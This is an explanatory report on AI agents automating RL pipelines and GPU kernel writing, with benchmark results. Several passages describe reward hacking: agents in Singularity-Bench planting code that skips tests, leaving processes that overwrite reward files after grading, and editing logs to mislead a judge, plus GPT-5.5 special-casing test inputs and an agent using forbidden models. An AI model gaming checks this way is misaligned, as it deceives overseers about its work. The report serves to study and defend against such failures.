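A merge request is another name for a pull request, and a smoke test is a brief run to check that a program starts and completes its first steps. A smoke test catches a missing file or an incompatible setting, but it is poor at catching code that runs normally and trains the model on the wrong thing. MiniMax does not say who accepts the agent's merge requests. If researchers see only the critical decisions, some code changes may reach an experiment without anyone reading them.

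In another example, M2.7 worked alone for more than 100 rounds on a scaffold (here much the same as a harness) to improve a model's programming performance. It studied failed attempts, planned and made a change, ran the evaluation, compared the scores, and decided whether to keep the change. It found better settings for random sampling, added an instruction to look for the same bug in other files after fixing one, and added a way to detect when the agent was stuck in a loop. MiniMax reports a 30% improvement on internal evaluation sets, all from changes to the software around the model rather than to its weights.

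The company does not say whether the 30% gain is relative or in percentage points, or whether it held out some tasks for a final test. A loop that tries 100 changes and keeps those with higher scores will keep some that scored higher only by chance. Kernel searches that pick the fastest of many noisy timings have the same problem. Testing on tasks the loop did not use would show how much of the gain is real.

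MiniMax also says its harness collects feedback, builds evaluation sets for internal tasks and revises itself based on the results. The agent thus writes part of the test that its own changes have to pass. A person approving those changes would do better to check first whether the test's tasks resemble the real work and whether its scoring rewards the right thing.

No outside group appears to have confirmed the Anthropic cases, OpenAI's account of the GPT-5.3-Codex run or MiniMax's figure of 30 to 50%. Press coverage does not confirm them either. The Decoder attributed the M2.7 account to MiniMax and noted its similarity to OpenAI's. Outsiders can test whether the released models could have done such work, but only the companies hold the logs and merge records that would show what the models did. The companies do have motives besides promotion. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating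 its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning about the dangers of this acceleration at the same time and called on AI companies to slow down.

### Agents that alter environments and running experiments

Other developers have built systems for parts of RL work that MiniMax mentions only briefly. One part is the environment, which consists of the task, the world in which the model acts, and the verifier that checks whether it succeeded. People usually code the interactions and the verifier by hand, according to a summary of *EnvHarness* (2026), a project led by Google Cloud AI Research with researchers from two American universities. The resulting environment is rigid, so a model that has solved all its tasks can learn nothing more from it.

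EnvHarness wraps an existing environment in a layer of software that reshapes it to target a particular agent's weaknesses, without changing the environment's own code. This should be easier to approve than an entirely new environment because there is less code to read. A reviewer would still have to check that the altered tasks are solvable and that the verifier's success criteria still fit them.

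*AutoRL* (2026) gives agents control over an experiment in progress. It divides an RL researcher's work among specialised agents that monitor training, investigate problems and revise the procedure. People set the task and resource budget beforehand. The agents intervene during a run because failures and numerical instability can appear at any time, and a full run is an expensive way to test a hypothesis. But a change proposed overnight must either wait until someone is awake or go ahead without specific approval. Under a fixed budget, people approve a range of possible changes and see the actual ones later.

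*Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes a much larger project at the infrastructure company Prime Intellect, in which more than 2,000 agents rewrote Prime Agent, the company's own agent software, in two weeks. They used over 10,000 sandboxes and 200 billion tokens, or close to 100 million per agent. The project ran on sandbox and inference systems that the company is building partly for RL, although Prime Agent itself is not an RL pipeline.

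Here the old program's features defined what the new one had to do, and the team used records of real sessions to find bugs. The same method could work for rewriting an RL pipeline if the new version is supposed to behave exactly like the old one. But many RL changes are meant to make the model learn differently, and comparing the new version with the old can't establish whether the new behaviour is right.

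### Faults that do not cause a crash

Two correct runs of an RL pipeline can produce different models by chance, so the pipeline, unlike a kernel, has no fixed expected output. It also generates its own training data. If a fault changes the model at one step, the changed model produces the next rollouts, so the effects of a small error can accumulate.

*Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment-Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists faults in established RL libraries, and none of these faults raised an error. RLlib gave an agent a reward of zero if it had no final observation, regardless of the reward the environment had returned. Version 0.4.2 of Tianshou dropped rewards that an agent earned while its opponent was moving. In one multi-agent wrapper, the trainer learned from the filler steps of dead agents as if those steps were real.

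Other faults affected the logs, which are often all that an approver looks at. With one setting in Gymnasium 1.3, each environment's log omitted the first reward and one step from every episode after the first. RLlib 2.53 could log one agent's total reward instead of the sum over several agents. The researchers also found a fault in their own specification that would make the server log a total reward of zero for a client program that followed it correctly.

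Most of these libraries are for games and simulated control. Several of the faulty versions are older than today's coding agents, so people evidently make such mistakes too. Agents add to the problem mainly by proposing more changes, each of which might contain a mistake.

### A wrong answer with a passing grade

The earlier example of eight rollouts, two of them right, shows how much harm one grading error can do. Suppose the grader passes one of the six wrong answers by mistake. The mean reward rises from 2/8 to 3/8, and the standard deviation from 0.433 to 0.484. The misgraded answer's advantage becomes

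(1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29.

| Rollouts | Advantage with correct grades | Advantage with one false pass |
|---|---|---|
| Two right answers | +1.73 | +1.29 |
| One wrong answer that passes | −0.58 | +1.29 |
| Five other wrong answers | −0.58 | −0.77 |

The update now reinforces the wrong answer exactly as strongly as the right ones, and it reinforces the right ones about a quarter less than it should. Because the group's average reward has risen, a chart of that average would show the fault as an improvement.

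Marking correct answers as wrong also does harm. If the grader fails one of the two right answers, that answer's advantage drops from +1.73 to −0.38, and the model learns to avoid it. Something similar happens when a sandbox breaks down and the pipeline scores the interrupted attempt as a failure. If all eight attempts would have passed but two were interrupted, the group should have no effect on training. Scoring the interrupted attempts as zero instead gives each an advantage of −1.73. If long attempts are interrupted more often, the model learns to stop early for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work.

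False passes do the most damage on tasks the model cannot yet solve. A group of eight failures normally has no effect, but if one is wrongly marked as a pass, it gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of that size, with no correct answer to compete with it. Occasional random errors may partly cancel out over many groups, but a flaw the model can exploit repeatedly won't, because each success makes the model more likely to try it again.

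Coding tasks have many such flaws, since the model can run commands on the machine that holds its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from RL, describes training on about 280 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix real bugs in open-source software. The reward was 1 if the tests passed and 0 otherwise. An agent with free use of the command line will try dangerous commands, so the pipeline needs a filter, partly to stop the agent from earning the reward by sabotaging the tests.

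In *Singularity-Bench*, Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied how far such sabotage can go. They had language models devise attacks on their benchmark, then told another model to carry them out. The benchmark uses Harbor, a common framework for running and grading agents. One attack planted code in the testing software that skipped the tests and reported success. In another, a hidden process outlived the agent's session and overwrote the reward file after grading. Having a language model judge inspect the agent's files did not solve the problem, because agents could edit their own logs to remove the evidence or leave a harmless-sounding explanation where the judge would read it.

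Zhou and colleagues then stopped every process the agent had left running, kept the logs where the agent could not read or change them, and ran the submitted code with restricted privileges. With these and two other safeguards, they caught all the attacks in their published selection. Because they had instructed the model to cheat, the results show what cheating was possible but are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary training. They also saw one agent break a rule without being told to cheat, by testing its work on models it was not allowed to use.

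### Old weights and mismatched probabilities

The transfer of new weights to the rollout engine can also fail without an error. If a copy never takes effect, the engine keeps generating attempts with the old model while the trainer treats them as the current model's work. *LoongSage* (2026), a report on a production RL framework, describes a less obvious case in which a block of weights had the same dimensions in both engines but a different memory layout. The copy finished normally but corrupted the block. A model with this fault can get worse for a long time while the usual metrics look normal.

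Even with correct copies, the small mismatch described earlier between the two engines' token probabilities remains. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects for this with a ratio for each token,

k = p / q,

where p is the trainer's probability for the token and q is the rollout engine's. When the engines agree, k is 1.

A small average difference between the token probabilities computed by the rollout engine and the trainer can hide large differences on individual tokens. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found small average differences per batch, but for a few extreme tokens the difference reached 1.0, which means that one engine gave the token a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0. In the RL runs for the multimodal model *LongCat-Next* (2026), a few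 tokens with large differences, or even one, often triggered the collapse of a sequence. The rollout engine typically gave such a token a probability above 0.4, while the trainer gave it as little as 0.01. For the other tokens in the sequence, the difference was around 0.001.

In a rollout of 1,000 tokens, one such outlier raises the average difference only from 0.001 to about 0.0014, which few people would notice on a chart. The ratio k for that token is 0.01/0.4 = 0.025, so the correction cuts its weight to a fortieth. But the ratio corrects only for the choice of that token given the text before it, and all the later tokens continue a text that the trainer's version of the model would rarely have written. The LongCat-Next developers report that other remedies delayed the problem by only a few training steps. They now detect individual mismatched tokens and exclude the affected data from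 training.

Stale weights and rounding differences both create a gap between p and q. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the part due to rounding differences stays roughly constant during training, while the part due to stale weights grows as the trainer's model moves away from the old one. A steadily widening gap is therefore a reason to check the weight transfer first. The paper also names two simpler causes. The pipeline may turn a rollout into text and back into tokens, which can change the tokens. Passing the original token IDs to the trainer prevents this. The engine may also report probabilities that do not match the sampling settings it used. Reporting the probabilities actually used for sampling prevents that mismatch.

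### Checks an approver can ask for

Each fault needs its own check, and a passing smoke test covers almost none of them.

| Fault | Check that should catch it | Signal that can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passes wrong answers | Grade known right and wrong answers; have people read passing rollouts; test the model with a separate grader | Rising average reward |
| Interrupted attempts count as failures | Record why each attempt ended, and leave out those that the infrastructure stopped | Normal completion of the run |
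| Environment's rewards get lost | Play a short episode with known rewards and compare the totals at both ends | The pipeline's own reward log |
| Rollout engine keeps old weights | Attach a weight version to every rollout; watch for a widening probability gap | A message that the copy finished |
| Copied weights are corrupted | Compare both engines' probabilities on a fixed text after each copy | Matching dimensions |
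| Engines disagree on a few tokens | Record the largest difference in each batch | The average difference |

*LoongSage* recommends monitoring the gap between the engines throughout training, because a test at the start misses faults that appear later. Graders should also be monitored throughout training, because a model may discover a flaw in one only after many updates, when the person who approved it has moved on to other work.

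A reviewer may have to read hundreds of rollouts to find a rare exploit. The GLM-5.2 run described earlier produced 64 attempts per step, or 6,400 in 100 steps. If one passing attempt in a hundred exploited the test, someone who read 50 passing attempts at random would have about a 40% chance of seeing an example. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 300, and they would still need to recognise the exploit. A separate grader with different tests can check every attempt, but it helps only if it does not share the first grader's flaw.

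A much stricter test is possible when a change should not affect learning at all. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment-Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* describes training small models twice, once with the environments inside the training program and once with them behind a new connection. The final weights were identical byte for byte in all nine pairs of runs. They still matched in 12 further runs with random delays of up to 25 milliseconds each way. A lost reward or a mixed-up step would almost certainly have changed the weights.

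Such a comparison is rarely possible with large language models, because ordinary GPU kernels can round differently when the number of requests in a batch changes. Batch-invariant kernels remove that source of variation by giving the same result for any batch size. A team could use them for a short comparison of the old and new pipelines and still train with faster kernels afterwards.

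## Benchmark tests of kernel writing

Company reports describe the kernels that turned out well, but a benchmark gives every model the same tasks and also records failures, so it can show how often a model succeeds. Reliable measurement has been difficult, because models can score well through flaws in the tests and an apparent speedup can become a slowdown when compared with a different baseline. In the more careful tests of 2026, large gains on single kernels mostly disappeared once the kernels ran inside a complete model. On one small set of tasks, however, the newest model tested wrote faster kernels than human experts had.

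### How a kernel benchmark works

Each task contains a reference program, usually a short piece of PyTorch code, and the model has to write a faster program with the same output. As in the production searches described earlier, the test software compares the two programs' outputs on sample inputs and then times them. The overall score is usually the geometric mean of the speedups s₁ to sₙ:

average speedup = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n).

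If one kernel is twice as fast as the baseline and another takes twice as long, the geometric mean of their speedups is 1×, while the ordinary mean is 1.25×. A few very large speedups can also dominate the ordinary mean. *LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a speedup of 22.2× by the ordinary mean and 2.7× by the geometric mean for the same set of kernels on an A100.

The first widely used test of this kind was *KernelBench* (2025). Its 250 tasks consist of 100 single operations, 100 short chains of operations and 50 whole models, many of them from the 2010s. With one attempt at each task, the language models of the time beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of tasks on average.

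METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, published in February 2025, showed how much that low score depended on the set-up. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, gave technical documentation to models of about the same generation and ran them in an agent program that kept eight attempts going at once. Whenever an attempt finished, the program chose one of the completed versions according to its speed and had the model improve it, for up to 300 attempts per task. The average speedup rose from 1.05× in the original results to about 1.8×. METR spent up to $35, compared with about $1 in the original test.

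METR scored a task as a 1× speedup if every attempt was slower than the reference, because a user could keep the old code. Its average therefore could not fall below 1×. METR also warned against concluding that models could replace kernel engineers. The reference programs were plain PyTorch, every task ran on a single GPU, and none involved training. The agents also failed to adapt FlashAttention 2, a well-known expert kernel, to new constraints. The models tested are long out of date, but several later benchmarks have the same limits.

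### How scores become inflated

Slow reference code is the most common problem. *D2K-BENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) timed PyTorch references and human experts' kernels for 26 demanding operations, and the experts' kernels were about 40 times as fast. On such tasks, a generated kernel could run 20 times as fast as PyTorch and still take twice as long as the expert's.

Lower precision can also produce a misleading speedup. Since the A100, NVIDIA's chips have offered a mode called TF32, which rounds 32-bit numbers slightly so that the chip's matrix circuits can multiply them, up to eight times as fast. One line of PyTorch code turns it on. The original KernelBench timed PyTorch with the mode off, so a generated program could appear much faster just by turning it on. In *KernelBench-Verified*, a stricter version of the benchmark from Meta and Stanford, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026)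 found that turning on TF32 alone made the PyTorch reference more than 1.5 times as fast on 24% of the tasks.

Other inflated scores come from kernels that skip the computation. One KernelBench task is to write a faster ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The test inputs were all between 0 and 1, so the correct output was identical to the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged if the input had the exact dimensions used in the test, and computed ReLU otherwise. The kernel passed with a speedup of 374×. The dimension check makes it unlikely that this was an innocent mistake.

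A reviewer could have rejected that 374-fold speedup without reading the code. The input holds 4,096 × 393,216 four-byte numbers, or 6.4 gigabytes, and an ordinary ReLU has to read all of it and write as much again. The test ran on an H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory that moves 4.8 terabytes per second, so the operation needs at least 2.7 milliseconds. A kernel 374 times as fast as even an ideal PyTorch version would finish in about 7 microseconds, which is too little time to move that much data.

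Models can also take shortcuts when tasks are badly designed. In three KernelBench tasks, the operations cancel out and the result is always zero. GPT-5.5 detected this and returned zeros, for speedups of 71×, 34× and 235×. Those three results would raise the geometric mean speedup over 100 tasks by about 14% compared with leaving the code for those three unchanged, though the shortcut would not help with a real kernel. METR removed 45 of the 250 tasks for similar reasons. In some of them, every correct output was within 0.01 of zero and the test tolerated errors of 0.01, so a program that returned only zeros would have passed.

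Timing is the other weak point. A GPU can process several queues of work at once, and a timer that covers only one queue misses work the kernel does in another. METR discarded 17 solutions that used multiple queues because it could not time them properly. Timings also depend on what is already in the chip's fast memory. Zeng and colleagues describe a kernel that was clearly faster than the original when they tested it alone, with inputs freshly loaded from main memory, but made the full model slower. In the model, the previous layer had just produced those inputs and they were still in fast memory, so the original code did not have the delay that the new kernel was designed to avoid.

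The best-known failure combined several of these problems. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which it said could write kernels that ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code. Within days, outside programmers who ran the published kernels found that some of the most impressive ones did not do the required work or ran slower than PyTorch. Sakana AI acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code and withdrew the claims.

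The flaw involved reused memory, and METR found the same kind of error in its own study. A test program computes the correct answer, stores it in a block of GPU memory and later releases the block without erasing it. The new kernel then receives the same block for its output, with the correct answer still in it. A kernel that writes nothing therefore passes the comparison and runs extremely fast. METR found one result that was far too fast, identified this error as the likely cause and removed the result. Filling the memory with meaningless values before each test, or running the new kernel before computing the correct answer, prevents the problem.

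A search that tries thousands of variants and keeps the fastest will keep a kernel that benefits from such a flaw, even if nobody told the model to cheat and the exploit arose by accident. Later figures for the AI CUDA Engineer are much more modest. In a comparison that Zeng and colleagues compiled from published results, it solved 82% of KernelBench's chained operations on an H100, with an average speedup of 1.21×.

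### KernelBench with a fairer baseline and hidden inputs

Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on the KernelBench tasks, excluding the three tasks whose output is always zero. Each model received the PyTorch code and wrote five solutions without seeing test results, and the fastest correct one counted. The reference now ran with TF32 enabled. Each kernel also had to give correct results on the original inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. The negative inputs expose kernels that use the ReLU shortcut.

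Under the old rules, GPT-5.5's kernels were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch. Under the new rules, they were 0.88 times as fast, and the other six models did worse.

| Model | Average speedup | Tasks solved | Tasks faster than PyTorch | Tasks using less memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88× | 98.4% | 53.0% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.80× | 90.7% | 51.4% | 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.61× | 89.9% | 39.7% | 54.3% |
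| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.60× | 87.9% | 42.1% | 55.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.57× | 94.3% | 40.5% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48× | 96.8% | 42.9% | 63.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.47× | 93.5% | 40.9% | 61.9% |

The averages cover only the tasks a model solved, so failures do not explain the low speeds. By then, most of these models could easily write a correct kernel but still had difficulty writing a fast one.

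Most of the drop in speedup came from the change in baseline. For chained operations, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.67× to 0.88× when the PyTorch baseline could use TF32, and the hidden inputs lowered it only slightly more, to 0.85×. Hidden inputs mattered more for single operations, where cheating is easiest. On 21.2% of the tasks, the new baseline alone cut the speedup of at least one of the seven models by half or more. On another 11.6%, the hidden inputs alone exposed a faulty kernel, and both happened on 2.4%.

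Zhang and colleagues also measured peak memory, which earlier tests had left out. GPT-5.5's correct kernels needed more memory than PyTorch in 28% of cases. GPT-5.5 saved memory on 82% of single operations but on only 36% of whole models. In training, extra memory use may force engineers to use smaller batches or more chips.

Some wrong kernels passed even the stricter test. Two language models examined the 453 kernels that had passed and were faster than PyTorch, and after a manual check Zhang and colleagues counted four as genuine cheats. One multiplied along the wrong dimension of a table, but the task asked only for the average over about a billion random entries, which was nearly the same as the correct average. Another computed running products and stopped as soon as a product reached zero. The test did not detect this shortcut because, with all four sets of inputs, the products reached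 zero within about 150 of the 32,768 steps.

The average of 0.88× may be slightly too low. In one of the paper's case studies, GPT-5.5 left a matrix multiplication to NVIDIA's library and fused the four small operations after it. PyTorch took about 0.95 milliseconds for the whole job, including 0.15 for the small operations. The new version ran at 0.21 times PyTorch's speed, taking about 4.5 milliseconds. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small savings from fusion and some inefficiency in the new kernel, but those effects seem far too small to make it nearly five times slower. A more likely cause is that the multiplication ran without TF32 while the reference used it. The researchers acknowledge that the new baseline penalises models that hand work to NVIDIA's library, and treat this as intended.

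A second experiment avoids this problem by using 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses the fast matrix circuits by default. GPT-5.5's kernels then averaged 0.90× PyTorch's speed on single operations, 1.63× on chains and 1.12× on whole models, or about 1.2× over all the tasks it solved. It also solved fewer tasks. Both experiments used PyTorch's eager mode as the baseline, and the compiler would have been a faster baseline on the longer tasks. Without any feedback, the best of these models therefore wrote kernels that were roughly as fast as ordinary PyTorch and probably slower than compiled PyTorch.

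### One attempt or many

Engineers run kernels as they develop them, and so do the production systems described earlier. CUDA Agent, which Dai and colleagues presented in February 2026, is closer to that practice. It is a model trained by reinforcement learning to work as an agent, writing kernels and revising them after compiling, testing and profiling the code. Zhang and colleagues cite it as a demonstration that such feedback improves both correctness and speed.

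CUDA Agent's success is compatible with the 0.88× average because KernelBench-Verified tests what a general-purpose model writes before it has seen any measurements, while CUDA Agent shows what a specialised model can achieve after seeing many. In METR's experiment, results were still improving after 200 to 300 attempts, which gives some idea of how large the difference can be.

The objection about baselines still applies to agents that use feedback. Many published speedups were measured under the original KernelBench rules, and Zhang and colleagues expect retesting under the stricter rules to change the conclusions substantially. Feedback also gives agents a new way to cheat. An agent that learns which hidden input its kernel failed on can add a special case for that input without fixing the underlying error, so the hidden tests have to stay hidden through every round.

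### Tests against production code

In *FastKernels*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) used the kernels in production software as the baseline, because a laboratory would not replace its current kernels with a program that merely beats plain PyTorch. Their benchmark has 384 tasks from 47 models, in levels from single operations to layers and complete models. They tested five agents on the kernels of 11 of those models, using B200 GPUs and a total of 6,900 hours of agent time.

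When tested in isolation, kernels from four of the agents averaged between 1.6 and 6.6 times the speed of the production versions, depending on the agent and the level. The fifth agent, Dr. Kernel, is a model trained by reinforcement learning to write kernels. Its kernels were slower than the production versions on average at every level.

Oliaro and colleagues then inserted each agent's winning kernels into the complete models and ran real requests. Only 22 of 110 combinations worked unchanged. After they removed the kernels that crashed or corrupted a model, the remaining sets gave average speedups of 0.96× to 1.25×. Some smaller models gained much more, up to 2.2× for an image-recognition model, but serving speeds for language models stayed within 6% of the original.

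Amdahl's law can't fully explain this, because the 6.6× figure is for whole layers, which account for most of a model's running time. Part of the explanation is that many of the fastest kernels were removed. Some conflicted with PyTorch's compiler, and others crashed on input sizes that the isolated test had never used. These two causes accounted for 86% of the removals with a known reason. Other kernels passed every individual check but made an image generator produce meaningless textures. Production software also removes many delays between operations, so some of the savings measured in isolation were probably not available there.

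Kernels that work separately can fail together. When Oliaro and colleagues ran each agent's winning layers on top of the same agent's lower-level kernels, 26 of 71 layers stopped giving correct results. When the agents rewrote the layers on top of the finished lower-level kernels, the number of correct winning layers rose from 45 to 80. An approver who merges separately tested kernels should therefore test them together.

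The isolated scores also ranked the agents misleadingly. Claude Code's layers ran on average 4.7 times as fast as production code, while those of KDA, an agent that adds planning and review steps around the same Claude model, ran 3.0 times as fast. In complete models, however, KDA's remaining kernels gave valid results in all 11 cases and Claude Code's in only six. KDA scored three times as high on the benchmark's combined measure of speed, correctness and coverage. This advantage came from reliability, since the two agents' speedups in the valid models hardly differed.

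Atrex-Bench, a benchmark from Alibaba, measures how close agents can come to the hardware limit. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, built it from their records of which operations took up time on more than 10,000 accelerators serving real users. It covers 30 operations and 440 input sizes. The score weights each operation by its share of production time, with attention alone making up 36% and the top five operations about 64%.

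The limit for each input size follows from the bound given earlier. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, reached 10.7% of the limit on the weighted score, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 5.9%. On the typical operation the models solved, Opus 4.7's kernels ran at 0.99 times the speed of the production kernels, and GPT-5.5's ran at 0.85 times.

A tenth of the limit can be close to production speed. Without weighting, Opus 4.7 also reached about a tenth of the limit on a typical operation, and it ran almost as fast as the production kernel, so the production kernels can't have been much nearer the limit there. The main weakness was in operations limited by arithmetic, which tend to use the most production time. Opus 4.7 typically reached 0.9% of the limit on those, compared with 20.7% on operations limited by memory. GPT-5.5 typically reached 7.4% on the operations limited by arithmetic. Reducing memory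 traffic is mostly a matter of fusing operations, but keeping the arithmetic units busy requires careful scheduling of work inside the chip.

Yang and colleagues also made the test unusually hard by requiring the agents to use FlyDSL, a programming language almost absent from their training data, on a non-NVIDIA accelerator. Some agents avoided the language. Qwen3.7-Max gave correct results for 84.8% of the input sizes, but its FlyDSL code accounted for only 43.8% of the running time, and existing PyTorch or vendor routines took up much of the rest. Calling a good existing routine is sensible for a company that only wants the right answer, but it makes the correctness figure a misleading measure of kernel-writing skill.

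These conditions help explain why agents easily beat production kernels in isolation in FastKernels but not in Atrex-Bench. The stronger agents in FastKernels typically spent 6 to 12 hours on each operation, on widely used NVIDIA hardware. A case study of Yang and colleagues' own agent, which has profiler feedback and a library of expert notes, also supports this explanation. The agent raised one model from 28% to 42% of the hardware limit and beat the production version on both attention kernels tested.

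### Agents against human experts

A 2026 contest at the machine-learning conference MLSys offered a more independent comparison, since outside judges measured every entry. Teams submitted 245 entries, writing kernels for serving language models on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao et al., 2026) reports that the University of Washington team took a first, a second and a third place with kernel code written entirely by Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex and not edited by any person.

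The people still made many decisions. They set the same steps for every kernel: write a correct version in Triton, a relatively simple GPU language, then translate it into CUDA, which gives more control, then profile and improve it. In the agent-assisted entry, a person also told the agent which bottleneck to work on next, usually in a single sentence, such as an instruction to use the chip's matrix circuits. The agent diagnosed the problem, changed the code and measured the result. The person judged when a kernel was correct enough to start optimising, but never opened the source file.

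For the other two entries, the agent also chose the strategy. One of these came first for a type of attention kernel, while the team's assisted entry for the same kernel came second. This shows that an agent can be competitive without human direction on a well-defined kernel. It does not show that human direction was harmful, because the contest listed fully automatic and assisted entries as separate categories. The contest also supplied the task, the correctness test and the scoring, which people would produce in a company. Oliaro and colleagues add that the teams had 13 weeks for five kernels, so even automatic entries had far more time than a normal benchmark allows.

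D2K-Bench has the most recent results and is the only one of these benchmarks to include GPT-6 Astra. Li and colleagues chose 26 operations from widely used training and serving software where experts had found a clever way to reduce the work. Each agent had up to 350 turns to write, test and profile a Triton kernel on a B200. It did the task once with only the specification and once with a written explanation of the expert's design, but never saw the expert's code.

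The benchmark scores speed relative to the first correct kernel from another model, Claude Fable 5. Experts scored 2.33 on that scale. Dividing each model's score by 2.33 gives its speed relative to the experts:

| Model | Speed relative to experts, no guidance | Speed relative to experts, with guidance | Tasks solved (without / with guidance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.15× | 1.43× | 26 / 26 |
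| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.59× | 0.99× | 26 / 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56× | 0.86× | 26 / 26 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.51× | 0.58× | 21 / 25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.50× | 0.59× | 22 / 25 |

The last two rows include a penalty for unsolved tasks. GPT-6 Astra is the only model that beat the experts, even without their ideas. The other four models' kernels ran at about half the speed of the experts' kernels or a little more, so describing the five models as a group would leave out the main result.

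The comparison with expert kernels has some limitations. Li and colleagues used one expert kernel per operation for all its input sizes, whereas the agents could tune theirs to the three or so sizes in the test and submit the version that measured fastest. The expert code comes from well-known software, much of it open source, so the models may have seen it in training. The benchmark also timed the operations alone, and the FastKernels results suggest that such gains may not carry over to a full training run.

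In one task, the expert guidance is a different algorithm for Muon, an optimizer used in training. Muon repeatedly transforms a large gradient matrix, here 4,096 by 11,008. The direct method multiplies with this matrix twice in each of five steps. The expert design does most of the updating on smaller 4,096 by 4,096 matrices and returns to the large one only in the middle, to limit rounding errors, and at the end. This reduces the multiplications with the large matrix from ten to four, which tuning the direct method could not achieve.

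The same task exposed a weakness in scoring against a hardware limit. Some agents' Muon kernels took less time than the supposed minimum, because that minimum was based on the arithmetic of the direct method. Atrex-Bench treats any result above 100% of its limit as a measurement error, which would be wrong for a kernel with a better algorithm. When a kernel appears to beat the limit, a reviewer has reason to check whether it skipped necessary work, as the ReLU shortcut did, or used an algorithm that requires less work.

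Guidance made Claude Opus 4.8's kernels 67% faster, GPT-5.6 Sol's 53% and GPT-6 Astra's 24%. Most of GPT-6 Astra's gain came from the explanation of the algorithm. The other two models gained more from added advice on low-level techniques than from added advice on how data should move through the chip. Experts who no longer write kernels can therefore still make an agent's kernels considerably faster by describing a good design, even when those kernels are already faster than the experts' own.

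## Tests on whole training and serving systems

In a kernel benchmark, the agent knows which operation it has to speed up, but an engineer with a slow training job usually has to find the cause first. It may be a kernel, a badly chosen setting, a cache that is too small or the way the job divides the model among the chips. *RSIBench-Infra*, which Wu and colleagues published in November 2026, tests whether agents can find and fix such problems themselves. In two-thirds of the results, they made the whole system more than 10% faster. Agents did much worse in another 2026 test, where they had to answer an open research question with no fixed score to raise.

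### Twenty systems to speed up

Sixteen of the 20 tasks involve serving a model and four involve training one. They use between one and 32 chips, either NVIDIA's H20 GPUs or Huawei's Ascend accelerators. The models range from a speech generator with 1.7 billion parameters to Kimi K3, a language model with 2.8 trillion. Each agent starts from a working system that follows an official public recipe. It has up to eight hours and may change software at any layer, from launch settings to individual chip instructions, but not the model, hardware or workload.

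A separate job then checks the quality and speed of the agent's version. For most of the language models, the quality test is a set of 100 questions about long texts. That is too few to reliably detect a loss of two or three percentage points in accuracy, so passing mainly rules out serious damage.

Wu and colleagues counted a result as a success if the new version passed its gate and ran more than 1.10 times as fast as the baseline. Of 130 results from seven models, 86 met that standard.

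| Model | Successes | Median speedup | Average working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 16 of 20 | 1.33× | 3 h 36 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 of 10 | 1.34× | 3 h 25 min |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 of 20 | 1.28× | 5 h 26 min |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 14 of 20 | 1.21× | 6 h 53 min |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 20 | 1.28× | 6 h 29 min |
| Kimi K3 | 12 of 20 | 1.13× | 5 h 09 min |
| Seed Evolving | 10 of 20 | 1.09× | 5 h 42 min |

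Claude Opus 5.5 can't be ranked against the others because its API stopped the work on ten tasks as a possible violation of safety policy, including eight of the nine tasks that involved serving a conventional language model. GPT-6 Astra did best among the six models with complete results. On average it used less than half of the eight hours allowed, so it might have gained more if it had kept working.

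Wu and colleagues also compared each result with an estimate of the hardware limit. If the baseline takes time t_b, the agent's version takes t and the limit is t_h, then

score = (t_b − t_h) / ((t − t_h) + (t_b − t_h)).

An unchanged system scores 0.5 and a system at the limit scores 1. GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.667, which on a single task would mean the agent had removed half of the avoidable running time.

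### What the agents changed

The most common improvements were to caching and memory use, in 39 of the 130 submissions. Another 35 used a compiler or had the GPU replay a recorded sequence of operations, which saves it from waiting for instructions. Kernel work was less common, but all 15 submissions with specialised matrix kernels succeeded, as did 15 of the 20 that fused operations.

Speculative decoding had one of the highest success rates, succeeding in 22 of 23 cases. A method that needs little compute predicts several tokens ahead, and the full model checks them in one pass. Many serving programs already support this, so an agent may only have to switch it on or adjust it. In one task, for example, DeepSeek V4 Flash raised the number of predicted tokens from four to eight. Kimi K3 turned on a different feature, graph replay, which the system's recipe had left off.

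Other gains required new code. GPT-6 Astra wrote an attention kernel for GLM-5.3, and its version of the whole system ran 1.80 times as fast. Qwen3.8-Max reached a 3.33× speedup on the language model Inkling by combining speculative decoding with a larger cache that extended into the host computer's memory. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved the largest gain the paper describes, 6.11×, on LLaDA2.1-mini, an unusual language model that generates text by repeated refinement.

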